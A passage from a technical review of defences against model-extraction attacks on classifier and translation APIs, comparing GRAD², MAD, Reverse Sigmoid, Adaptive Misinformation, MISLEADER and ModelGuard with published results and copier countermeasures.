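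The five-point results involve even larger distortions, though all stay within the limit of 1.0. "One point of accuracy" is therefore a fair summary of the loss for customers who read only labels, but it badly understates the loss for those who use the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues published the altered posteriors with their code, so anyone can measure that loss directly. It would be useful to count how many answers cross a threshold such as 0.8, in addition to the two existing measures.

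### What a degraded copy is worth

With an error of 16.4%, the copy is still right 83.6% of the time. It makes more than twice as many mistakes as the served model, whose error is 7.0% after the alteration, but it keeps 89% of the original model's accuracy. The undefended copies in *Knockoff Nets* kept between 81 and 96%, which the paper considered a success. By that standard, GRAD² has degraded the CIFAR-10 copy without making it useless.

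The defense protects the company more on the harder tasks. For the same one-point loss, the distribution-aware copy of the CIFAR-100 model is right 56.6% of the time (75% of the original's accuracy), and the copy of the bird model is right 45.9% of the time (56%). The defense did not cause all of the bird copy's shortfall, since the undefended copy kept only 73% of the original's accuracy. Still, few people would pay for a bird identifier that is wrong more often than right, though it is far better than random guessing among 200 species, which would be right only 0.5% of the time.

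Whether a degraded copy is worth having depends on what the copier could have done instead. In their *Model Privacy* framework, Wang and colleagues compare the cost of copying a model with the cost of collecting real data and training an equally good model from scratch. In a talk about their work, Mazeika and colleagues imagine a legal data set that costs $2 million to collect and a copier who can produce an equivalent one through the API for $10,000. Suppose a defence makes the copy so much worse that it only matches a model trained on $200,000 worth of honest data. The copier loses most of the benefit but still saves 95% of the cost of building that weaker model honestly.

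Wang and colleagues' formal measure of a defence's strength doesn't account for how accurate a copy the copier needs. It is based on the number of queries needed to bring the copy arbitrarily close to the served model. If altered answers always left the copy with some error, that number would be infinite and the defence would count as infinitely strong, even if the copy stopped at 84% accuracy and the copier was happy with that. Someone sorting holiday photographs probably doesn't need the last ten points of accuracy, though a competitor selling a rival service may.

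The copy's error rate also doesn't measure how useful the copy is for finding inputs that fool the served model. An attacker may want a copy only for that purpose, and one with mediocre accuracy could still be good enough. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether it is.

### Choosing a budget

Suppose a company serves a ten-label model like the CIFAR-10 one and has 10,000 labelled test photographs. Some of its customers read only the top label, while others send a photograph to a person whenever the top probability is below 0.8. The company considers three budgets.

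It counts the test photographs whose top two probabilities are within ε of each other, since only their labels can change. It then runs GRAD² on them and checks the altered labels against the true ones. The counts in the first four rows below are invented, but they fit the one-point loss at a distance of about 0.5. The figures for the copy's error come from Mazeika and colleagues' results for a distribution-aware copier, on the assumption that the average distance roughly equals ε.

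| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that could change | 100 | 200 | 520 |
| Correct labels that become wrong | 9 | 24 | 130 |
| Wrong labels that become correct | 4 | 9 | 30 |
| Rise in classification error | 0.05 points | 0.15 points | 1.0 point |
| Honest probability sure to stay above 0.8 | above 0.85 | above 0.90 | none |
| Copy's error (9.0% with no defence) | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |

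The company would choose ε = 0.5 if it looked only at classification error, but this budget could lower an honest probability of 1.00 to 0.75, so customers with a threshold of 0.8 could not rely on any answer staying above it. At ε = 0.2, every answer with an honest probability above 0.90 still stays above 0.8, but the copy's error rises by only about one point, and the company also has to pay for the extra computation. Neither budget is attractive for this company. It would make more sense to use ε = 0.5 for customers who need only labels, if they accept a few more errors, and to look for another way to protect the exact probabilities.

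The company could also alter answers only for accounts it suspects. Wang and colleagues designed Caliber for this. The company chooses how much accuracy a suspicious account should keep, and Caliber calculates the necessary noise from the typical gap between the model's top two raw scores. With a curve fitted to each model, accuracy was usually within about 1% of the target, in relative terms. Other accounts receive unaltered answers, so the average honest customer loses much less. But a customer whom the company suspects by mistake gets the full noise. Wang and colleagues point out that customers who use the full list of scores notice the noise at much milder settings than those who read only the label.

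## Other ways of altering answers, compared

A company that finds GRAD² too disruptive for its customers can alter answers in other ways. MAD, the most similar method, also calculates each alteration from the copier's likely next training step. Other defences distort the probabilities with a formula, give false answers when a query looks unfamiliar, or retrain the served model so that its ordinary answers are harder to learn from. These defences rely on different assumptions about the copier, which is largely why the best one varies by task.

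### Turning the update as far as possible

Orekondy and colleagues designed MAD to find the answer ỹ within the perturbation budget whose update ỹᵀG has the lowest cosine similarity to the honest update yᵀG. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the altered update, so the problem is not a linear programme and the greedy algorithm doesn't solve it. When they tried improving an answer in small steps, the search often got stuck at poor answers.

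They use a shortcut instead. For each label, the company calculates how far the copier's update would turn if the answer put all its probability on that label. It picks the label that produces the largest turn and moves the model's original answer towards it until it reaches the limit on how much the answer may change.

Suppose the company can see the toy copy, which gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The honest answer is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Putting all the probability on cat would turn the update by 11 degrees, compared with 120 for truck and 131 for dog, so MAD moves the answer towards dog. With ε = 0.2, the customer receives 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04. Cat and truck each lose the same fraction of their probability, whereas gradient redirection would take probability from the lowest-valued label first.

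With ε = 1.2, MAD returns 0.14, 0.85 and 0.01, which turns the update by 125 degrees. But the answer 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 is the same distance from the honest one and reverses the update completely. MAD does not find this answer because its shortcut only moves towards a single label. The example also shows that the angle is not a convex function, so the theorem Orekondy and colleagues use to justify the shortcut does not apply. Under that theorem, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region.

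MAD needs the whole gradient table G to calculate the angle for each label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. On a data-centre graphics processor, Orekondy and colleagues measured an increase from 2 to 9 milliseconds per answer for CIFAR-10, from 4 to 447 for the 200 bird species, and from 5 to 816 for a collection with 256 categories. Mazeika and colleagues measured 2.66 seconds for MAD on the bird task, six times as long, and 0.42 seconds for GRAD², which is close to Orekondy and colleagues' time for MAD. The two groups used different networks and processors, so these figures don't show which method is faster, but they suggest that the size of GRAD²'s speed advantage depends heavily on the code and hardware.

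MAD damages the copy considerably when the company accepts some loss of accuracy in the served model. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests, the copy of the bird model fell from 65.1% to 41.9% accuracy while the served model lost two points. They also tried a version that never changes the top label, but a copier who trained only on top labels recovered almost all the lost accuracy.

### Choosing the most misleading translation

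A translation service usually returns only text, so it has no posterior to adjust, but it can choose among several good translations of the same sentence. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) adapts MAD to text by making use of this choice.

They first showed that copying works. On news text, their copies of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-to-German services scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. They estimated that the training data could cost as little as $10.

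They tested the defence on their own German-to-English model. For each sentence, the company follows these steps:

1. Generate the usual translation and 100 alternatives, using five different methods for picking words.
2. Discard any alternative whose BLEU score, measured against the usual translation, is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
3. Calculate the update that each remaining alternative would cause in a stand-in model. The stand-in consists of ten versions of one translation model, saved at different stages of its training.
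4. Return the alternative that turns the update furthest from the usual translation's update. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the turn is smaller than average, return the usual translation.

The model normally translated one German sentence as "other places in the country had similar rooms". The alternatives included "other sites in the country", which means much the same, and "another place in the country", which wrongly changes the plural to a singular. The BLEU threshold limits how many words change, but it doesn't account for whether the changes affect the meaning.

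At one setting, the served model's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7, so the copy went from 0.1 points behind to 1.1. Wallace and colleagues call this a small competitive advantage, which seems fair. Their copier had the same architecture, training settings and source sentences as the served model, which probably made the copier's updates easier to predict with the stand-in.

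The defence also made the copy less useful for attacking the original, an effect Mazeika and colleagues did not test for GRAD². Wallace and colleagues used the copy to find nonsense inputs that it translated into offensive or threatening sentences. Without a defence, 38% of these inputs also worked on the original. The defence lowered this to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on the threshold. Some of these attacks will probably always carry over, since 11.5% did so between two models trained on separate halves of the data.

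The main practical problem is the amount of computation, because the company has to generate 100 extra translations for every sentence and run backpropagation on each one that passes the threshold. Even then, the company finds only the most misleading of the translations it generated.

### Probabilities with two possible meanings

Reverse Sigmoid needs neither a surrogate nor gradients. It comes from *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, and it changes each probability yⱼ by a fixed formula:

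ŷⱼ = α × [yⱼ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)]

Here s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The company chooses β, which controls the size of the change, and γ, which controls its shape. The factor α rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it, with the largest increases for the smallest probabilities, so two different original probabilities can produce the same altered one. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, original values of 0.01 and 0.13 both become about 0.22 before rescaling. A copier who knows the formula still can't tell which one was the original, and the number of possible combinations of original values can double with every label.

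The top label stays the same, so the copier can ignore the probabilities and train on labels alone. The paper's defense is meant to force the copier to do this, because the copy learns less from each query when it has only labels. On handwritten digits, a copier with undefended probabilities matched 97% of the served model's labels using 300 sample images, while one with labels alone reached only 96% using 19,200.

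Honest customers lose most of the information in the probabilities. Suppose a ten-label model gives cat 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other labels. With the same β and γ, the customer receives 0.22 for cat and about 0.09 for each of the others, an ℓ1 distance of 1.5 from the original answer. With hundreds of labels, the formula can raise so many tiny probabilities that all the labels end up with almost the same probability.

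### False answers to unfamiliar queries

Altering every answer harms honest customers as well as copiers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, avoid much of the harm to customers by giving false answers only to queries that look unfamiliar. They reason that a copier who lacks the company's training data has to send something else, such as pictures of cats to a classifier of dog breeds.

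Adaptive Misinformation treats a query as unfamiliar if the served model's top probability falls below a threshold. To make this test more reliable, the company also trains the served model to give uncertain answers to a collection of unrelated pictures. It then trains a second network, the misinformation model, to give the correct label a low probability. The defence shifts gradually from the served model's answer to the misinformation model's answer as queries become less familiar. Running both networks takes less than twice the computation of the served model alone.

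Kariyappa and Qureshi also argue that these false answers reveal less than MAD's. MAD mixes the honest answer with a misleading one, so traces of the honest answer remain. The misinformation model's answer is meant to be unrelated to the honest one. In a test on 17 kinds of flowers, the copy reached 14.3% accuracy under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% under MAD. The served model's accuracy was about 91% in both cases.

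The defence has two weaknesses. A copier with suitable pictures gets mostly unaltered answers, and an honest customer with an unusual picture gets a deliberately false one. These false answers are particularly bad for customers who use a low top probability as a warning that the model doesn't recognise something.

### Training the defence into the served model

A company can also prepare the whole defense before it opens the service. HoneypotNet does this to plant a trigger in the copy. MISLEADER does it to make the copy inaccurate, as does Isolation and Induction.

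In Isolation and Induction, Guo and colleagues train the served model alongside a simulated copy. On the company's own training images, they adjust the served model's answers so that the simulated copy's updates turn away from those the true labels would cause. On unrelated images, they train the served model to give answers close to those the simulated copy already gives, which leaves the copy little to learn. For the toy copy, an answer of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 would produce no update. A third training goal keeps the served model accurate. The gradients of these goals often conflict, so Guo and colleagues remove the conflicting part of each one before taking a step.

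The finished model answers as quickly as an undefended one. Guo and colleagues compared it with MAD and Adaptive Misinformation, adjusting those two defences so that the served models had similar accuracy. The table shows the copy's accuracy when the copier trains on full probabilities. In the seed-image attack, the copier starts with 150 of the company's own training images and changes them slightly to make more queries.

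| Task and attack | No defence | MAD | Adaptive Misinformation | Isolation and Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Knockoff Nets | 71.6% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | 79.6% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Knockoff Nets | 50.9% | 37.4% | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Clothing, seed images | 71.1% | 57.7% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| Digits, seed images | 73.0% | 61.7% | 81.2% | 57.9% |

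Isolation and Induction does best against Knockoff Nets, where the queries come from unrelated collections. It has almost no effect on the seed-image attack on clothing, and Adaptive Misinformation seems to help the copier on digits. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the seed images being close to the training data. MAD doesn't depend on distinguishing queries that resemble the training data from those that don't, and it reduces the copy's accuracy in both seed-image tests. The strongest result, a copy accuracy of 9.7% on CIFAR-100, also depends on the copier using the probabilities, since a copy trained on top labels reached 22.0%.

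Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, drop the assumption that copiers send unfamiliar queries. They point out that companies now train models on large amounts of varied public data, and copiers may have similar data. Their defence replaces the served model t with a new model d, trained to minimise

L(t(x), d(x)) − λ L(c(x̃), d(x̃))

L measures how much two models' answers differ, and c is a simulated copy. The first term keeps the new model close to the original on training images x. The second rewards it for answers that the simulated copy fails to match on x̃, which are cropped, rotated or recoloured training images. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The two models train in turns, with the simulated copy learning to match the new model's answers. Guo and colleagues do almost the opposite on unrelated images, where they train the served model to agree with the simulated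 copy.

Cheng and colleagues train three networks of different designs in this way and return the average of their probabilities. They tested the defence mainly against copiers who train another network to invent queries. These copiers sent 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100. The defence reduced the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.4% to 40.7%, while MAD reduced it to 78.1% and gradient redirection to 79.3%. On CIFAR-100, the defence reduced accuracy from 58.7% to 15.3%, while the other two each reduced it to about 39%.

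The served model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy, so an undefended average of three networks would have been a more informative baseline. The company has to run all three networks for every answer.

The main tests are a poor check of MISLEADER's central claim because they use invented queries, which often look nothing like real photographs. Running Knockoff Nets with pictures similar to the training data is a better check. Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER also beat the other defences in this test, by more than five points in many cases.

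### The 2022 comparison

Mazeika and colleagues compared GRAD² with MAD, Reverse Sigmoid, Adaptive Misinformation and a simple form of random noise. The noise defence mixes each honest answer with a one-hot label chosen at random from the labels other than the top one. The table gives the copy's error, as a percentage, when each defence costs the served model one point of accuracy:

| Task and copier | Random noise | Adaptive Misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
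|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distribution-aware | 9.8 | 10.4 | 12.6 | **16.4** |
| CIFAR-10, knowledge-limited | 12.2 | 12.7 | 15.1 | **17.5** |
| CIFAR-100, distribution-aware | 38.5 | 38.2 | 43.0 | **43.4** |
| CIFAR-100, knowledge-limited | 50.9 | 47.6 | 52.2 | **55.2** |
| CUB200, distribution-aware | 48.5 | 53.8 | 49.6 | **54.1** |
| CUB200, knowledge-limited | 53.8 | **64.7** | 55.4 | 57.9 |

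GRAD² is clearly ahead on CIFAR-10. Against distribution-aware copiers, it leads MAD on CIFAR-100 and Adaptive Misinformation on CUB200 by less than half a point each. Without margins of error, those two results are effectively ties. Reverse Sigmoid is missing because its average ℓ1 distance exceeded the limit of 1.0.

These are the copy's errors at an average ℓ1 distance of 0.5:

| Task and copier | Random noise | Reverse Sigmoid | Adaptive Misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
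|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distribution-aware | 9.3 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 9.5 | **15.5** |
| CIFAR-10, knowledge-limited | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 11.5 | **17.0** |
| CIFAR-100, distribution-aware | 38.5 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 | **44.1** |
| CIFAR-100, knowledge-limited | 50.6 | 50.8 | **61.2** | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| CUB200, distribution-aware | 50.7 | 45.9 | 53.8 | 51.7 | **55.6** |
| CUB200, knowledge-limited | 57.1 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 57.1 | **58.3** |

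Mazeika and colleagues tested six budgets, three for accuracy loss and three for ℓ1 distance. Across these budgets, GRAD² causes the highest copy error in 14 of 18 comparisons involving distribution-aware copiers, but in only 9 of 18 involving knowledge-limited ones. On the knowledge-limited bird task at an ℓ1 distance of 0.1, it causes the lowest copy error of the five defences, though less than a point separates them.

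### Why the ranking changes

Adaptive Misinformation works well when it can tell a copier's queries from a customer's. The knowledge-limited copier sends the bird model pictures of general objects, which are easy to recognise as unfamiliar, so the company can answer most of them falsely while rarely misleading a customer who sends a picture of a bird. On CIFAR-10, the distribution-aware copier sends pictures of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as honest customers, so the defence can't catch many more of these queries without also misleading customers.

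It also beats GRAD², by 58.6% to 56.4%, against the distribution-aware copier of the bird model once the company gives up two points of accuracy. This is less surprising given that ImageNet has matching categories for very few of the 200 species, so most of that copier's pictures probably show birds the served model was not trained to recognize.

Averaging the ℓ1 distance over the copier's queries is somewhat unfair to Adaptive Misinformation, because a completely false answer to a copier adds a large distance even if honest customers never see one like it. This measure also excludes Adaptive Misinformation from the knowledge-limited bird comparison at a five-point loss, where its average distance exceeds 1.0. At a two-point loss, Adaptive Misinformation already raised the copy's error to 70.6%, compared with 60.7% for GRAD².

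That exclusion leaves random noise as the strongest rival at five points, with a copy error of 65.1% against 65.2% for GRAD². The likely reason is that the copier has few queries for each label. If a copier has thousands of pictures per label, random mistakes spread evenly over the wrong labels and the right one still stands out. With only 150 pictures per label, the mistakes are less likely to average out. The table shows how many points each defence adds to the copy's error at a five-point loss:

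| Task and copier | Queries per label, roughly | Random noise adds | GRAD² adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distribution-aware | 18,400 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10, knowledge-limited | 5,000 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, distribution-aware | 1,600 | 4.3 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100, knowledge-limited | 500 | 10.0 | 19.2 |
| CUB200, distribution-aware | 150 | 15.7 | 20.4 |
| CUB200, knowledge-limited | 150 | 23.8 | 23.9 |

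Across the tasks, random noise becomes steadily more effective as the number of queries per label falls, though the tasks differ in other ways too. GRAD² depends much less on the number of queries per label, as expected if its pushes add up. Calculating gradients may therefore help a company little against a copier that makes few queries, but a lot against one that makes many.

MAD does best in one of the accuracy comparisons. Against the knowledge-limited CIFAR-10 copier, its copy error is 25.9% at a five-point accuracy loss, compared with 22.4% for GRAD². Mazeika and colleagues don't explain why. MAD probably has to distort the probabilities heavily to reach 25.9%, since at a distance of 0.5 its copy error is only 11.5%, compared with 17.0% for GRAD².

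GRAD² also had an advantage unrelated to its algorithm, because its surrogate had been trained on the copier's queries, while MAD used a random surrogate, as Orekondy and colleagues recommend. In MISLEADER's tests, where the copier generates queries during the attack, gradient redirection and MAD performed about equally. This fits the idea that part of GRAD²'s lead came from training its surrogate on the queries in advance, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

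The results for Adaptive Misinformation vary even more between studies. Guo and colleagues found that it cut the CIFAR-100 copy's accuracy from 50.9% to 24.1% while lowering the served model's accuracy by 1.6 points. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, which used queries from the same collection, it cut the copy's accuracy only from 55.5% to 49.0% when the served model lost two points. The studies used different networks, and the choice of unrelated pictures for training the detector may also matter. A company should therefore test these defences on its own model before relying on a published ranking.

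### The defences side by side

Only GRAD² takes an arbitrary target direction as an input. The translation defence could in principle do something similar if it ranked its candidates by how far they push the stand-in along a chosen direction, but Wallace and colleagues did not try this.

| Defence | What the company needs | Main costs | Copier it suits | Can it aim at a chosen behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
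| GRAD² | A surrogate, ideally trained on the copier's queries | About four extra forward passes per answer; altered probabilities for everyone | One who sends many ordinary-looking queries, known in advance | Yes, through z |
| MAD | A surrogate with random parameters | One backward pass per label; altered probabilities for everyone | One who trains on full probabilities, even with familiar queries | No |
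| Translation defence | A similar translation model saved at ten stages | 100 extra translations per sentence; slightly worse text | One whose model resembles the stand-in | Possible in principle, but untested |
| Reverse Sigmoid | Settings tuned to the task | Almost no computation; badly distorted probabilities | One with few queries who relies on probabilities | No |
| Adaptive Misinformation | A collection of unrelated pictures | Up to twice the computation; false answers to unusual honest queries | One whose queries look unfamiliar | No |
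| Isolation and Induction | Unrelated pictures and a simulated copy | Retraining, but no extra work per answer; slightly lower accuracy | One whose queries look unfamiliar | No |
| MISLEADER | The training data and a simulated copy | Training three networks and running all of them for every answer | One who invents queries; possibly one with familiar queries | No |

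## Testing the defence against a copier who knows about it

The greedy algorithm finds the strongest push for a single training step, but the copier takes many thousands of steps and keeps only the finished copy. A copier who suspects a defence can also edit the answers before training on them.

### Why the push fades

A copy stops moving once it reproduces the altered answers. Its update is a blend of the rows of G, and row i is the gradient of log fᵢ, where fᵢ is the probability that the copy gives to label i. The gradient of log fᵢ equals the gradient of fᵢ divided by fᵢ. If the copy's own probabilities supply the proportions of the blend, the result is

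Σᵢ fᵢ ∇log fᵢ = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ = ∇(Σᵢ fᵢ) = ∇1 = 0

The copy's probabilities sum to one whatever its parameters are. So when the copy gives a photograph exactly the altered probabilities ỹ, the update ỹᵀG is zero, and its inner product with z is also zero, whichever direction the company chose.

In the cat example, the company replaced 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 with 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The update to each of the toy copy's raw scores is the delivered probability minus the copy's current probability. The three updates start at +0.20, −0.15 and −0.05 and shrink to zero as the copy's probabilities approach 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The finished copy gives truck a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.05, but its top label is still cat. If the company never changes a top label, a copy that fits every answer perfectly will agree with the served model's label on every query.

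GRAD² does make real copies worse, so they must differ from this ideal. The copy may not fit the answers closely, since it has limited capacity and trains for only 50 epochs. Some of the altered answers have the wrong top label, and a copy that fits them learns the mistake. The copy may also fit the queries well but do badly on new photographs. This matters most for a knowledge-limited copier, whose queries include no pictures from the task the copy will be used for.

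The third explanation probably accounts for much of the damage. On CIFAR-10, altering the answers by an average ℓ1 distance of 0.5 lowers the served model's accuracy by about one point, so most top labels are still right, but it raises the distribution-aware copy's error by 6.5 points. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how closely the finished copies fitted the altered answers, which would help to distinguish the three explanations.

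In every case, the defence acts only through the list of photographs and answers, which the copier stores on their own computers and can change.

### Keeping only the top label

The copier's simplest countermeasure is to discard the probabilities and keep only the top label. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with knowledge-limited copiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These copiers started with a higher error than those who used the full altered answers, because a label alone carries less information. But their accuracy fell less as the company allowed larger alterations, since an alteration that leaves the top label in place doesn't change what they train on.

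The researchers conclude that GRAD² is robust to this countermeasure, because training on labels gave the copier a higher error in most settings. This slightly overstates the robustness, since a copier with a few hundred correctly labelled photographs can train both kinds of copy, test them and keep the better one. The strength of the defence at any budget is therefore the lower of the two error rates. The copier should use the probabilities at small budgets and the labels at large ones, so the company gains less from a large budget than the main results suggest.

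This was the only countermeasure they tried. It requires no knowledge of how the defence works.

### Working back to the original answer

A copier who knows how the defence works may be able to estimate the original posterior. The defence would turn only some original posteriors into a given altered answer. If these are all similar, their average is close to the true original, and the copier can train on that average almost as if there were no defence. This average is called the Bayes estimator, and no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error.

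Tang and colleagues built the main test of this threat. They trained four served models and gave each copier 50,000 photographs, the same network design as the served model and the ability to reproduce the company's alteration for any posterior. They required MAD to leave every top label unchanged and to stay within an ℓ1 distance of 1.0. These were the accuracies of the copies:

| Defence and copier's method | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
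|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
| MAD, answers used as delivered | 66.2% | 49.9% | 59.4% | 83.6% |
| MAD, top labels only | 72.5% | 49.1% | 55.5% | 83.5% |
| MAD, earlier recovery method | 80.2% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 84.8% |
| MAD, strongest recovery method | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |

MAD looks effective against a copier who trusts the answers, lowering the Caltech256 copy's score by 17 points and the bird copy's by 21. The strongest recovery method reverses nearly all of this loss.

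To save computing time, the researchers drew that method's candidate originals from near the true posteriors. A real copier would lack this help, because only the company has the true posteriors. The researchers argue that the copier still didn't know which candidate belonged to which photograph, and that the shortcut stands in for a copier with far more computing power.

The results for Adaptive Misinformation, whose false answers should reveal little about the honest ones, suggest that the help mattered a lot. On the bird task, the earlier recovery method lowered the copy's accuracy from 52.1% to 39.1%, as expected if there was little to recover. The strongest method raised it to 71.6%, slightly above the accuracy with no defence.

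The last row of the table is therefore best read as an upper limit. Even without access to the true posteriors, the earlier method, D-DAE, undid 83% of MAD's damage on Caltech256, about half on CUB200 and CIFAR-100, and a third on CIFAR-10. That is enough to show that MAD's results against unsuspecting copiers greatly overstate its protection.

Reverse Sigmoid did no better, although its formula is meant to make the original probabilities ambiguous. The strongest method brought the Caltech256 copy to 82.8%. To keep the distortion near 1.0 with 256 labels, Tang and colleagues had to set the formula's strength, β, to only 0.008. At that setting, before rescaling, the formula gives two original probabilities the same altered value only if they lie within about 0.002 of 0 or 1, so the copier can recover all the others.

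Recovery helped less when the copier started from 1,000 photographs and generated the other queries from them. Without a defence, this copier reached 63.2% on Caltech256. MAD lowered that to 8.5%, and the best recovery brought it back only to 36.3%. This copier uses its unfinished copy to design new queries, so early damage to the copy probably makes later queries worse.

### What this implies for GRAD²

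Tang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper but did not test GRAD², so their results don't show how well it resists recovery. It does, however, share several features with the defences that failed.

Like MAD, GRAD² always produces the same altered answer for the same photograph, surrogate and budget, and each answer depends on only one photograph. Both defences move a limited amount of probability, leaving much of the original answer intact. MAD preserves the ratios between the probabilities it shrinks, and GRAD² leaves most labels' probabilities unchanged, at least with a small budget.

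GRAD² destroys some information that MAD keeps. In the earlier example with four labels and ε = 0.2, the company turned (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03) into (0.70, 0.13, 0.17, 0). It would have sent the same answer if the original had been (0.70, 0.18, 0.07, 0.05). Once the algorithm reduces a label to zero, the copier can't tell how much probability that label had. But the two originals are very similar, and a copy trained on either would learn nearly the same thing.

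ModelGuard-W, one of the defences that Tang and colleagues designed, is mathematically closer to GRAD² than MAD is. Both solve the same kind of linear programme, but in ModelGuard-W the value of label i is −log yᵢ, so the company moves probability towards labels to which the served model assigns low probability. An added condition keeps the top label in place.

Gradient redirection was the strongest defence in the study against copiers who used the answers as delivered, limiting copy accuracy to 56.0% on Caltech256 and 32.1% on CUB200. The strongest recovery method raised these figures to 80.8% and 67.7%. D-DAE, the recovery method that works without help, lowered them to 51.0% and 23.1%. A copier without help did better by keeping only the top labels, which gave 72.5% and 49.1%.

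A well-informed copier could therefore probably undo much of GRAD²'s effect, but a realistic one may not be able to. That depends partly on how well the copier can guess the company's ranking of the labels, which comes from a private surrogate. MAD's surrogate is also private, and the study assumed that the copier could reproduce its effects. GRAD²'s surrogate may be easier to imitate than MAD's random one, because it was trained on the copier's own queries.

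Unlike the tested version of MAD, GRAD² can change top labels. This helps the company because a copier who keeps only the labels inherits some mistakes, but honest customers receive the same mistakes.

### Giving many photographs the same answer

The other defence in the study, ModelGuard-S, aims to make recovery impossible by giving many different originals the same altered answer. The company keeps a list of stored answers for each top label and handles each query as follows:

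1. Compute the honest posterior and find its top label.
2. Look through the stored answers for that label, oldest first, and return the first one within an ℓ1 distance of ε.
3. If none is close enough, store the honest posterior at the end of the list and return it.

Suppose ε = 0.4 and the first cat photograph has the posterior (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The list is empty, so the company stores this answer and returns it. The next two photographs have posteriors of (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). Both are 0.30 away from the stored answer, so the company returns (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for each. A fourth photograph, at (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), is 0.70 away, so it starts a new group.

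A copier who knows the rule can work out which posteriors belong to a group but can't tell them apart. The best estimate for each photograph is the average of its group. Tang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error of every possible recovery method. For a single answer, it amounts to

average squared error ≥ (d / 2πe) × exp(2h / d)

where d is the number of probabilities that can vary freely, one fewer than the number of labels. The quantity h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the original remains after the copier has seen the altered answer. Larger groups leave more uncertainty and so force a larger error. The limit gives no protection to the first photograph in each group, whose honest answer the company returns unaltered.

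Searching the list from the oldest answer prevents a leak. If the company returned the closest stored answer instead, a photograph's answer could change after a new group appeared nearby, and the copier could infer that the original lay near the boundary between the two groups. The researchers tested such a version by sending the same 50,000 queries twice. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed. For those photographs, averaging the two answers reduced the typical distance to the original from 0.300 to 0.193.

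Grouping works only if the groups are broad. Rounding every probability to one decimal place also gives different originals the same answer, but the groups are so small that the best copy still reached 81.8% on Caltech256.

### Label-only answers set the limit

For each defence, the table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any tested method produced. "Top label only" means the company returns no probabilities.

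| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| MAD | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% |
| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 85.4% |
| Top label only | 75.8% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-S clearly resists recovery better than MAD does. Its apparent lead over label-only answers on three of the four tasks can't be a real advantage, because ModelGuard-S never changes a top label. A copier can discard its probabilities, keep exactly what a label-only service would have sent, and train by whichever method works best on labels. In these tests, that method was to send several cropped or mirrored versions of each photograph and average the answers. The researchers tried it with the full ModelGuard-S answers but not with the ModelGuard-S labels alone.

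By the same reasoning, no defence that preserves top labels can hold a well-informed copier below the accuracy that label-only answers allow. Such a defence can lower that copier's accuracy by at most the difference between the first and last rows, which is 18 points for the bird model, 7 for Caltech256, 5 for CIFAR-100 and less than 2 for CIFAR-10. A ten-label model is so easy to copy from labels alone that altering its probabilities hardly matters. To do better, a company has to return some wrong labels, as GRAD² does with larger budgets, and its customers then receive them too.

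ModelGuard-S therefore serves customers better than label-only answers do. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could still use a low top probability to spot unfamiliar pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed at 0.8 or above with ε up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above with ε up to 1.5. Label-only answers always score 0.5, since they give every picture the same top probability. ModelGuard-S also adds almost nothing to the response time.

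The defence still greatly reduces accuracy for customers who rely on exact probabilities. The copying results are for ε = 1.0, which could change the model's original probability of 0.95 for cat to 0.55. A smaller ε would reduce such errors but also create smaller groups and make recovery easier.

### Gradient redirection in other groups' tests

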